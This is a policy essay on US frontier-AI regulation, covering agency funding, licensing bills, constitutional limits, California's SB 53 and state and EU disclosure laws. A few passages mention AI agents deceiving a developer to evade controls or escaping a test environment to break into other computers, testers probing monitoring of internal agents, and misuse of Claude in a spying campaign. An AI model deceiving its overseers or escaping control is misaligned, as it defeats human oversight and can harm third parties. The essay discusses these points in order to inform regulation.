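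Charging only for applications would make the agency's income less steady. If developers submitted ten models instead of 14, the agency would lose $40 million, enough to pay 114 staff. It would have a financial reason to welcome more releases and to classify minor updates as new models. A developer could also threaten to withhold its next application during a dispute.

The law could reduce these risks by setting total fees in advance, as Congress does for drugs, and charging developers by formula. It could also make the fee permanent, so the agency would not have to negotiate its income with five companies every five years. Congress would still need to review the formula, but it could do so after hearing from the public and without a date when the funding expires.

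Funding the agency from general taxes would remove fee-paying developers' direct influence over its budget. But the agency would depend on Congress and the president, who could cut its funding after an unpopular license refusal or because a developer lobbied them to. Government shutdowns could also interrupt its work. The FDA reviewed drugs slowly before 1992 partly because it relied on general taxes.

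A levy on computing power would charge developers for each operation used in training. If the 14 models together use 7 × 10²⁷ operations, a charge of $20 million per 10²⁷ would raise the $140 million. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York, would pay $2 million, and one trained with twenty times as much would pay $40 million. The charge would fall mostly on the largest developers, making the agency more dependent on one or two of them. Their computing use also grows quickly, so Congress would have to lower the rate regularly to keep revenue constant. Collecting from cloud and chip companies would add payers, although several of the largest cloud companies also build frontier models.

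The table shows what a sixth developer would pay if it trained one model of 10²⁶ operations and the agency's budget stayed at $140 million.

| Source of money | Newcomer's cost in a year | Who could put pressure on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Nothing | Congress and the president |
| Fee for each application | About $9 million | A developer that holds back applications |
| Equal annual fee | About $23 million | Any large developer that might leave |
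| Levy on computing power | About $2 million | The developers that train the largest models |

A company of thirty people at $350,000 each spends $10.5 million a year on staff, so an equal annual fee would more than triple that cost. Waiving the fee for a first application, as the FDA does, would help such a company. The waiver should depend on revenue or computing power rather than headcount, since a small team with rich investors can train a very large model. If two of the 14 applications had waivers, the other 12 would cost $11.7 million each, a manageable increase for large developers.

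With so few developers to pay fees, the best arrangement is probably a mixture of taxes and fees. Taxes could pay for a permanent core of experts, so that no developer's departure would threaten their jobs, and fees set by a formula based on computing power or revenue could pay for reviews. From the start, the law should allow the agency to spend fees on monitoring after release. The agency would still depend on developers for information and as future employers of its staff.

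Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework would fund a new authority from charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An early version of California's SB 1047 would have let a new state office charge developers fees, but legislators removed that office before the final vote, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The European Union pays for its AI Office from its general budget. Under plans that rely on private evaluators, developers generally pay the evaluators directly.

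### When the clock runs out

The FDA occasionally misses its goal, and the company has to keep waiting. According to the FDA's list for 2025, it approved Symvess, an artificial blood vessel for treating injuries, after 12.3 months instead of eight. The deadline still affects reviewers, because the FDA must report its record to Congress and to the companies before each renewal. Carpenter's results therefore come from a system in which a missed deadline never leads to automatic approval.

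Under a rule of automatic approval, the developer could release its model as soon as the review deadline passed without a decision. The 1938 drug law worked this way, as would the American AI Security Act. The rule protects developers from an agency that never answers. But a developer could submit several models at once or send its most difficult evidence late, and an overworked agency might miss a danger. Officials could declare the application incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, but they could also use that method to delay a safe product indefinitely.

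Automatic refusal prevents an unreviewed release, but it can reward an agency for doing nothing. Unlike open-ended waiting, though, it gives the developer a decision to challenge in court. The judge would have little to examine unless the law also required the agency to explain what evidence was missing.

An extension makes sense if the agency needs more time to answer a specific question, such as whether a safeguard works after a repair. Unlimited extensions would make the deadline meaningless. An AI law could allow one 30-day extension, require the agency to publish its reason without revealing anything that would help attackers, and start the review period only when the application contains a fixed list of test results. The agency should have only a few days to check for those results, so that it cannot delay the review by claiming that an application is incomplete.

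After the extension, the application should fail if tests have shown a dangerous ability and the developer has not proved that its safeguards work. If testers have found no such ability, the developer should be able to offer the model through its own service, where it can monitor use and withdraw access. Publishing the model's parameters should still require an explicit decision, because the developer could not withdraw them afterward. The agency should also refund the fee for a late decision, provided that a reserve covers the refund and reviewers' pay does not depend on it.

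The default also determines what a budget cut does. Under automatic approval, Congress could disable the licensing law by refusing to pay for reviewers, without voting to repeal it. Under automatic refusal, the same cut could stop new frontier models from reaching the public. A law with either default therefore needs a guaranteed minimum budget, and the agency should publish its staffing and late decisions each quarter so that outsiders can see when it is no longer doing real reviews.

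## The 2023 Senate licensing frameworks and their successors

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to create a licensing agency for AI. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he suggested licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models "above a threshold of capabilities". The proposed agency could also revoke licences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Pillsbury names four senators from both parties who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

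In July, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, published a fuller licensing proposal. A developer would need a licence to widely release a model that could seriously threaten public safety, and would have to show that it met safety standards to get one. They thought the government might also have to license development, which would require a company to protect the model from theft, assess the risks before training and keep a record of incidents. They presented licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside voluntary certification and penalties imposed by a regulator.

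### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman. In September 2023 they published a short legislative framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to give the oversight body information about its models and run programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

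The licensing body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. To prevent industry capture, the senators would hold its staff to strict conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by AI could sue the companies, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over their users' posts, does not protect AI.

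The senators gave examples of models that would need a licence but set no measurable threshold, and they did not settle whether a company without a licence could train a model or use it internally. The licence conditions concern a company's procedures, so a developer could run all four programmes, discover a dangerous ability in its model and still qualify. The framework has no deadline for decisions, no right of appeal and no schedule of penalties.

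Supporters noticed some of these gaps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, responded that the government must define safety, responsibility and harm before it can license developers. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) called for specific criteria, adjusted as better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. It also proposed a quick exemption for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detectors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the framework.

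According to Inside Privacy (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. The bill he and Hawley introduced two years later no longer included a licensing requirement.

In July 2023 Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had already introduced a licensing bill aimed at large companies instead of powerful models. Their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act would have required online platforms, including generative AI services, to get a licence if they exceeded thresholds for monthly users and annual sales. Top executives would have had to certify every year that their company was obeying rules on competition, privacy, foreign access to data and harm to users. The bill suited senators worried about the power of companies such as Google and Meta, but a small company could still have released a dangerous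 model without a licence. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### From a licence to a compulsory test

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a narrower plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or built for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work. Developers would notify the government before training and get a licence before release. Evaluators would consider only whether the model had enough safeguards against risks in those four areas. They could license a low-risk model for open-weight release and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

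This plan left fewer choices to the regulator than Blumenthal and Hawley's, but it did not define "sufficient safeguards" or set a penalty. It also listed four candidates for regulator: a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. A developer could use a finished model internally without a licence but would have to protect it from theft. Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill based on the plan in December 2024, and it lapsed a few weeks later.

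The Center for AI Policy (2025) then published a model law that combined private audits with a government permit. Independent auditors would check a developer's safeguards, and a new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more protection before issuing the permit. Developers that spent less than $1 billion on training would be exempt. A spending threshold is easy to understand, but it exempts more capable models as training gets cheaper. If the cost of building a model with given abilities halved every year, a developer could build today's $1 billion model for $250 million in two years without a permit. The model law was a resource for legislators and had no legal force.

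Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that the department could request a model's code, parameters and training data. A developer that refused could not legally deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, a figure also given in Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

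The bill would require developers to take part in the tests, but they could release a model even if the testers found a dangerous ability. The Energy Department would send Congress a recommendation each year for federal oversight, which could include licensing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation, and also notes that it contains no new funding. The bill had not left the Senate Commerce Committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

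Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, went much further in October 2026 with her National AI Charter Act framework, which would require every AI company to hold a charter and renew it every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would decide on the rest. Companies would also need federal approval to release high-risk systems. They could not own both AI models and the infrastructure that runs them, and their boards would need a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

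Broadband Breakfast points out that Jayapal has not defined "AI company". CB Insights, a market research firm, counted 498 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion in August 2025. If they all needed charters, Congress would have to vote on about 50 renewals a year. American state legislatures once voted on each corporate charter, which encouraged bribery and favouritism until general incorporation laws replaced the practice in the nineteenth century. Jayapal had not introduced the framework as a bill by late November 2026.

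| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Test | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses | Independent oversight body | Four safety and reporting programmes | No amount set; official enforcement and private lawsuits |
| Graham and Warren, 2023 | Platforms with many users and high sales | Licensing office in a new commission | Yearly certification by executives | Loss of the licence |
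| Romney and colleagues, 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus general or dangerous uses | One of four possible bodies | Safeguards against four dangers | None set |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | General-purpose models costing at least $1 billion to train | Frontier AI Administration | Independent audit, then government review | No permit; liability for damage |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody; the Energy Department only tests | Taking part, with no pass mark | At least $1 million a day |
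| Jayapal, 2026 | Any AI company; separate approval for high-risk systems | Congress or a new authority | Proof of safety in government facilities | Shutdown orders, forced separation and civil penalties |

### Can a regulator set the standard and enforce it?

Guha and colleagues wrote the most detailed critique of the 2023 proposals. They first asked whether licensing would prevent the harm that worried legislators. That year, teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reported that chatbots named four possible pandemic viruses for students within an hour and explained how someone might obtain them. Guha and colleagues found the four viruses and much of the other information on Wikipedia. They suggested that the government would do better to regulate the laboratories that make DNA to order.

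Governments can police laboratories and also license AI models. A chatbot can do more than an encyclopedia because it can answer follow-up questions and find the mistake in a failed experiment. But Guha and colleagues were right that a regulator should measure how much a model adds to existing sources, since refusing a licence prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere.

Their technical objections, that testers cannot imitate the typical use of a general-purpose model and that developers keep changing it, apply most strongly to broad proposals. Romney's group partly answered the first by naming four dangers, since a tester does not need to know everything people do with a model to check whether it can help attack a power grid. It is harder to settle when a changed model should be relicensed. Guha and colleagues note that the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices containing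 AI by August 2024, which shows that a regulator can handle AI products with a defined purpose. The FDA's experience is less useful for frontier models, which change more often and have no single purpose.

These critics also doubted that the government could hire enough experts, since fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went to work for it. A company could avoid the licence by training a model abroad or by building a smaller model that performed as well as a larger one. They thought licensing could also make models less safe by restricting the outside researchers who find flaws. They cited OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that had found more than 30,000 problems in open-source software, as an example of what openness can achieve.

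Guha and colleagues cited mixed evidence from licensed professions. Licensing seems to have improved care in some health occupations that previously had no rules, while other studies found smaller gains as requirements became stricter. If AI follows the same pattern, a short list of basic requirements would provide most of the benefit. They preferred to begin with incident reports and independent audits, and they opposed a single new AI agency because at least eight existing agencies already had relevant powers.

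### Permission and innovation

In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, objected to licensing in principle, arguing that developers should not need the government's permission to try something new. They said the requirement would delay useful products and that established companies could use it to keep out competitors. They preferred to apply existing laws and deal with particular harms as they appeared. Thierer calls this approach "permissionless innovation" and credits it for much of the growth of the American internet.

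The argument for enforcement over licensing is strongest when a harm is visible and the company can repair it. A regulator can order a company to fix a biased hiring tool and compensate the applicants. The early Kansas securities law also supports the concern that licensing hurts new companies, since officials refused more than half of the applicants and manufacturing appears to have suffered. But enforcement after a harm depends on finding it in time, and the FDA took more than ten years to remove ephedra from the market. Companies also cannot recall an open-weight model or compensate the victims of an epidemic.

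The better approach depends on the harm. Ordinary enforcement suits fraud, bias and bad advice, because victims can sue and regulators can learn from cases, but it does not suit mass casualties. The proposal from Romney's group reflected this difference better than Blumenthal and Hawley's, which would have licensed facial recognition and GPT-4 under the same system.

### Would a licence violate free speech?

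Language models produce text, so a licensing requirement for them could be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to control speech. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher conclude that a licence could survive a constitutional challenge if Congress designed it carefully. Scher works at an institute that favours halting dangerous AI development.

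Mark and Scher consider the parts of a model separately. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write and discuss them. In the 1990s, a federal court took this view of an encryption program that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish without an export licence. Mark and Scher think a model's parameters probably lack protection, because they are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads as an argument. Text that a person creates with a model is probably protected, because the person is speaking through a tool. The Supreme Court has not decided any of these questions.

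If a court treated the release of a model as speech, a licence would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts almost never let the government forbid a newspaper to publish. They are more tolerant of permit systems that have four safeguards: clear standards, a quick decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. Even those safeguards may be unnecessary if a permit system controls only how people speak, regardless of what they say.

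Some AI tests would not be neutral about content. Checking whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon means examining what its text says, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent, and that precedent would help an AI regulator trying to prevent a future harm.

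Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that safety training can change what a model says about politics, so a compulsory safety standard could indirectly censor lawful speech. They expect better training methods to reduce the problem. Officials could also abuse a vague standard, for example by treating criticism of the government as misinformation. The 2024 framework covers only four physical and cyber dangers, which would leave less room for such abuse than a general duty to manage "risk".

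The requirement to justify a refusal creates a problem that Mark and Scher do not resolve. An approval gate normally puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the Constitution put it on the government instead, the regulator would have to license many doubtful models. The Supreme Court may not require the government to bear that burden, since the leading opinion in a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses dropped the requirement. Congress could also reduce the risk of such a ruling by basing the licence on conditions that have little to do with speech, such as security against theft and cooperation with testers.

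None of the frameworks has all four safeguards. Blumenthal and Hawley set no clear standard, and Romney's group set no deadline or procedure for appeal. These omissions are weaknesses in the drafts rather than objections to licensing, since a bill could add the missing safeguards.

### How much can Congress delegate?

Opponents could also claim that Congress had given an agency too much power. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to rule that the EPA could not use an old air pollution law to push the country from coal to cleaner power. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

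These decisions mainly threaten licensing by presidential order. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Mark and Scher argue that the Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence and gives little support for stopping the release of a model. A new statute that expressly required licences would largely meet this objection. Congress would also have to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that has been easy to pass. The Supreme Court applied the test again in 2025 when it upheld a federal fund for telephone and internet service.

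The more practical difficulty is that rulemaking is slow. White House review of a major rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days and sometimes 180, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together these steps take about seven to twelve months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. At the recent pace, a new model would become the most capable four to seven times in that period.

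Mark and Scher suggest that Congress exempt some AI rules from White House review or public comment. Courts have accepted shortcuts in urgent cases, such as a rule that allowed officials to revoke pilots' licences on security grounds after the 11 September 2001 attacks. But an agency that skips public comment hears mainly from the companies it already talks to, which increases the risk of regulatory capture. Congress could instead require an expedited rule to expire after a year unless the agency completed the normal process.

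### The objections in 2026

The claim that chatbots add little to public sources has weakened since 2023. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, and released it with stronger safeguards. The randomised laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices, so the danger in biology remains uncertain. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Outsiders could not fully check the company's account, but it describes a model carrying out attacks, which public sources cannot do.

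Governments can also test models better than they could when Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and a year later they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The Energy Department has long experience with nuclear secrets, and in 2025 its nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96 percent accurate in early tests. But the companies cooperated voluntarily, so this work gives little indication of how well officials could test models from a developer that withheld information.

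The concern about standards is therefore only partly out of date. Government testers have become better at finding dangerous abilities, but a passed test is still weak evidence of safety. A licence that restricted models shown to have dangerous abilities would be much easier to defend than one that required proof of general safety, which would be no more workable now than in 2023.

Guha and colleagues' warning about the number of models has become more serious. Epoch AI's forecast implies about 50 new models above 10²⁶ operations a year in 2030. At the 29 staff-years per model in the earlier budget, reviewing them all would take about 1,450 staff instead of 400. Some of those models will be foreign, and many will be well behind the frontier. Romney's group wanted to review the threshold regularly, and Congress would have to let the agency raise it without a new law.

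Thierer and Chilson's case against requiring permission is weaker than it was in 2023, when the alternative to licensing was freedom to release a model. By 2026 the White House had intervened against particular models without any licensing law, an approach that even Londoño considered worse than a formal approval process. Licensing would still cause delay and favour established companies, but Congress would need to weigh those drawbacks against a system in which officials can already stop a model without published standards.

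## State and European disclosure laws, and whether they lead to licensing

Congress has passed none of these licensing plans. Several states, beginning with California, have instead passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. The European Union has similar rules and can also restrict models after release. Supporters often describe disclosure as a first step toward stronger regulation, and there is now some evidence on whether that regulation follows.

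### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the computation used to modify the model later. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these developers to publish a short report on each new model by the day they release it, with basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions.

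Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its release reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

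A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form does not count. That exclusion partly answers Guha and colleagues' objection that the chatbots in the MIT exercise mostly repeated what was on Wikipedia.

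Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could comply by stating that it does not use outside evaluators. Officials do not approve a developer's framework and cannot delay a release.

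A large developer must still follow its framework. The Attorney General can sue if it breaks the framework, misleads the public about it, or fails to publish a document or report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the Act does not specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or 30. At the invented cost of delay used earlier, about $95 million a month, delaying an average model for about eight hours would cost a developer $1 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing faces no fine under the Act.

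These rules give a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a particular test before every release.

Outsiders will rarely see a breach, so the state depends on employees to report one. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

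### What California removed before passing it

California legislators had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), it would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit their safeguards to outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

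SB 53 was narrower from the start, and legislators narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns.

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Changes to who is covered | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
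| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees |

The final version places little burden on new entrants. A developer below the revenue threshold can put the required facts in the documentation it would normally publish with a model. Large companies influenced the bill earlier, during drafting. Anthropic supported it, while technology trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments, and the amendments they obtained removed the only outside check on what companies report.

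### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo independent audits from 2028, an outside check that California dropped.

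The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

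Developers still don't need permission to release a model in Europe, and the model stays on sale unless the Commission acts. The European law thus requires disclosure and lets the Commission order sales to stop.

### The first year

Much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice. The California Legislature acknowledged in the Act that the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks, but it found their reporting inconsistent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on transparency. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for safeguards. Asking the same questions again would help show whether the law had changed anything.

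Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of its views. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Because the pledge was in the voluntary document, the Attorney General probably had no basis for objecting. If it had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish its reasons within 30 days but would not have prevented the change.

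Other developers had already loosened their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A month earlier, Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. SB 53 would now forbid Google's delay, because the report is due by the day of release, but it would still let OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a competitor.

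In the best-known allegation of a breach, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cyber capability, a level at which its framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this one could do.

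The dispute shows that rules a company writes for itself are hard to enforce, since the company that wrote the unclear sentence also explains what it meant. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for breaking a framework. The Attorney General could therefore ask a court to interpret the text. Even without a lawsuit, the published framework gave the watchdog specific commitments to cite against the company.

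There is little evidence of official enforcement. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers had retreated from or worked around their commitments in the previous two years. It gave no examples and mentioned no enforcement action, though investigators may be working in private. California's first official figures on incidents and employee reports are due from January 2027, without company names. By December 2026 the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

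The incident figures may be low, or even zero, when serious things have happened, because the definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a developer's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the agents had deceived the developer and it accepted that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

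### Does any law require safety practices to be adequate?

ARI also claimed that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI. This is true of the state statutes that are in force or soon will be. A California developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it complies with SB 53. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make this a duty. New York's final law takes the same approach.

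Illinois's audits could change this, depending on what the auditors check. Auditors who only compare a company's conduct with its own framework can catch broken promises but not inadequate ones. To judge whether the promises are adequate, they would need a standard that the company had not written. ARI wants the government to set that standard and to provide the audits itself at first, because ARI thinks a private auditing market does not yet exist.

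ARI's claim is too strong for Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them. The Commission can order safeguards if its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits companies to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but its weakness is that they propose the criteria themselves. The Commission can challenge those criteria, and a first contested case would show how much the duty to mitigate requires.

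Ordinary negligence law also requires reasonable care, and SB 53 leaves it in place. But a court applies it after someone has suffered harm, and the victim must prove what the developer did wrong. Published frameworks and test results might help victims prove this, so disclosure could strengthen liability even where the law requiring it sets no standard.

### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a release report when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months, including to help build the next one, without telling the public that it exists. The company's framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. State law exempts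 these summaries from public records requests, and only officials who need the information may see them.

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. The EU code calls for a description of how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", but a sentence or two could satisfy that. The AI Act also mostly excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. A regulator may therefore be unable to compare developers' documents even if it receives one from each.

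Charnock and colleagues would ask developers how long their internal models work without human direction, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool the company's monitoring. Developers would report at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. They could give sensitive answers to regulators or trusted outsiders and publish only summaries. Publishing everything could backfire, because a company might speed up its own internal research if it learned that a rival had shifted much of its computing power to such work.

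Even if the questions were better, companies would still write the answers themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher from the testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could not have reported those weaknesses in a summary, because it did not know about them. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the right to send in a tester.

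### The case for disclosure first

Transparency-first sequencing means enacting disclosure duties now as a step toward audits or licensing later. Its supporters say that regulators need evidence, standards and experienced staff before they can sensibly refuse a licence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* starts from what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but those that wait for proof may be too late to prevent the harm. *The California Report* therefore favours rules that generate evidence. Reports on companies' safety practices can show whether the government needs to do more and help officials direct limited enforcement resources at the worst conduct.

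The report also warns against waiting. Researchers had pointed out the early internet's security weaknesses years before a graduate student's program infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines in a single day in 1988. By then the insecure design was hard to replace. Disclosure can begin while the technology is still changing, because it does not commit the government to a particular test or safeguard.

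In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes how reporting duties could develop into licensing. Companies would first give notice of training runs, and later need approval before starting them. They would first describe their security, and later have to meet set levels of protection. They would first report on large data centres, and later admit inspectors. They would first share their own test results and later give independent testers access, until a regulator could decide whether to allow a release. Governments could enforce the scheme by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

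Belfield expects institutions, once they exist, to create pressure to close loopholes. Staff at a reporting office might notice which companies omitted a test, ask for a common format and then propose a minimum standard. New York's new office could develop this way. California's Office of Emergency Services is less likely to, because it handles every kind of emergency and SB 53 gives it only documents to read.

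In the earlier example, the gate's advantage of $400 million per model comes to $5.6 billion a year for 14 models, before subtracting the gate's extra cost. That advantage disappears if the gate stops no more dangerous models than disclosure does. Starting with disclosure therefore costs little unless regulators can already recognise dangerous models, in which case it costs a great deal.

Regulators also have to learn something from disclosure if it is to prepare them for licensing, and they may learn less from published summaries than from direct access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers examine non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies used the findings to repair them. This access was voluntary, but a disclosure law meant to prepare regulators for licensing would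 make it compulsory.

### The case against

Disclosure can satisfy the public's demand for action without reducing the danger. *The California Report* describes how the first federal tobacco rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packets warning that smoking "may be hazardous". Companies had lobbied for that line instead of stronger warnings, and they opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. They also kept casting doubt on research that their own scientists had confirmed. The report concludes that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent parties must check companies' claims. SB 53 adopted the report's proposals for public reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection but does not require outside evaluation.

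So far, AI disclosure laws have not ended demand for further regulation. Illinois added audits after California passed SB 53, and members of Congress have continued to propose stricter bills. The clearest drawback of SB 53 is that it replaced the stronger duties of SB 1047, though Newsom had vetoed that bill before anyone drafted SB 53.

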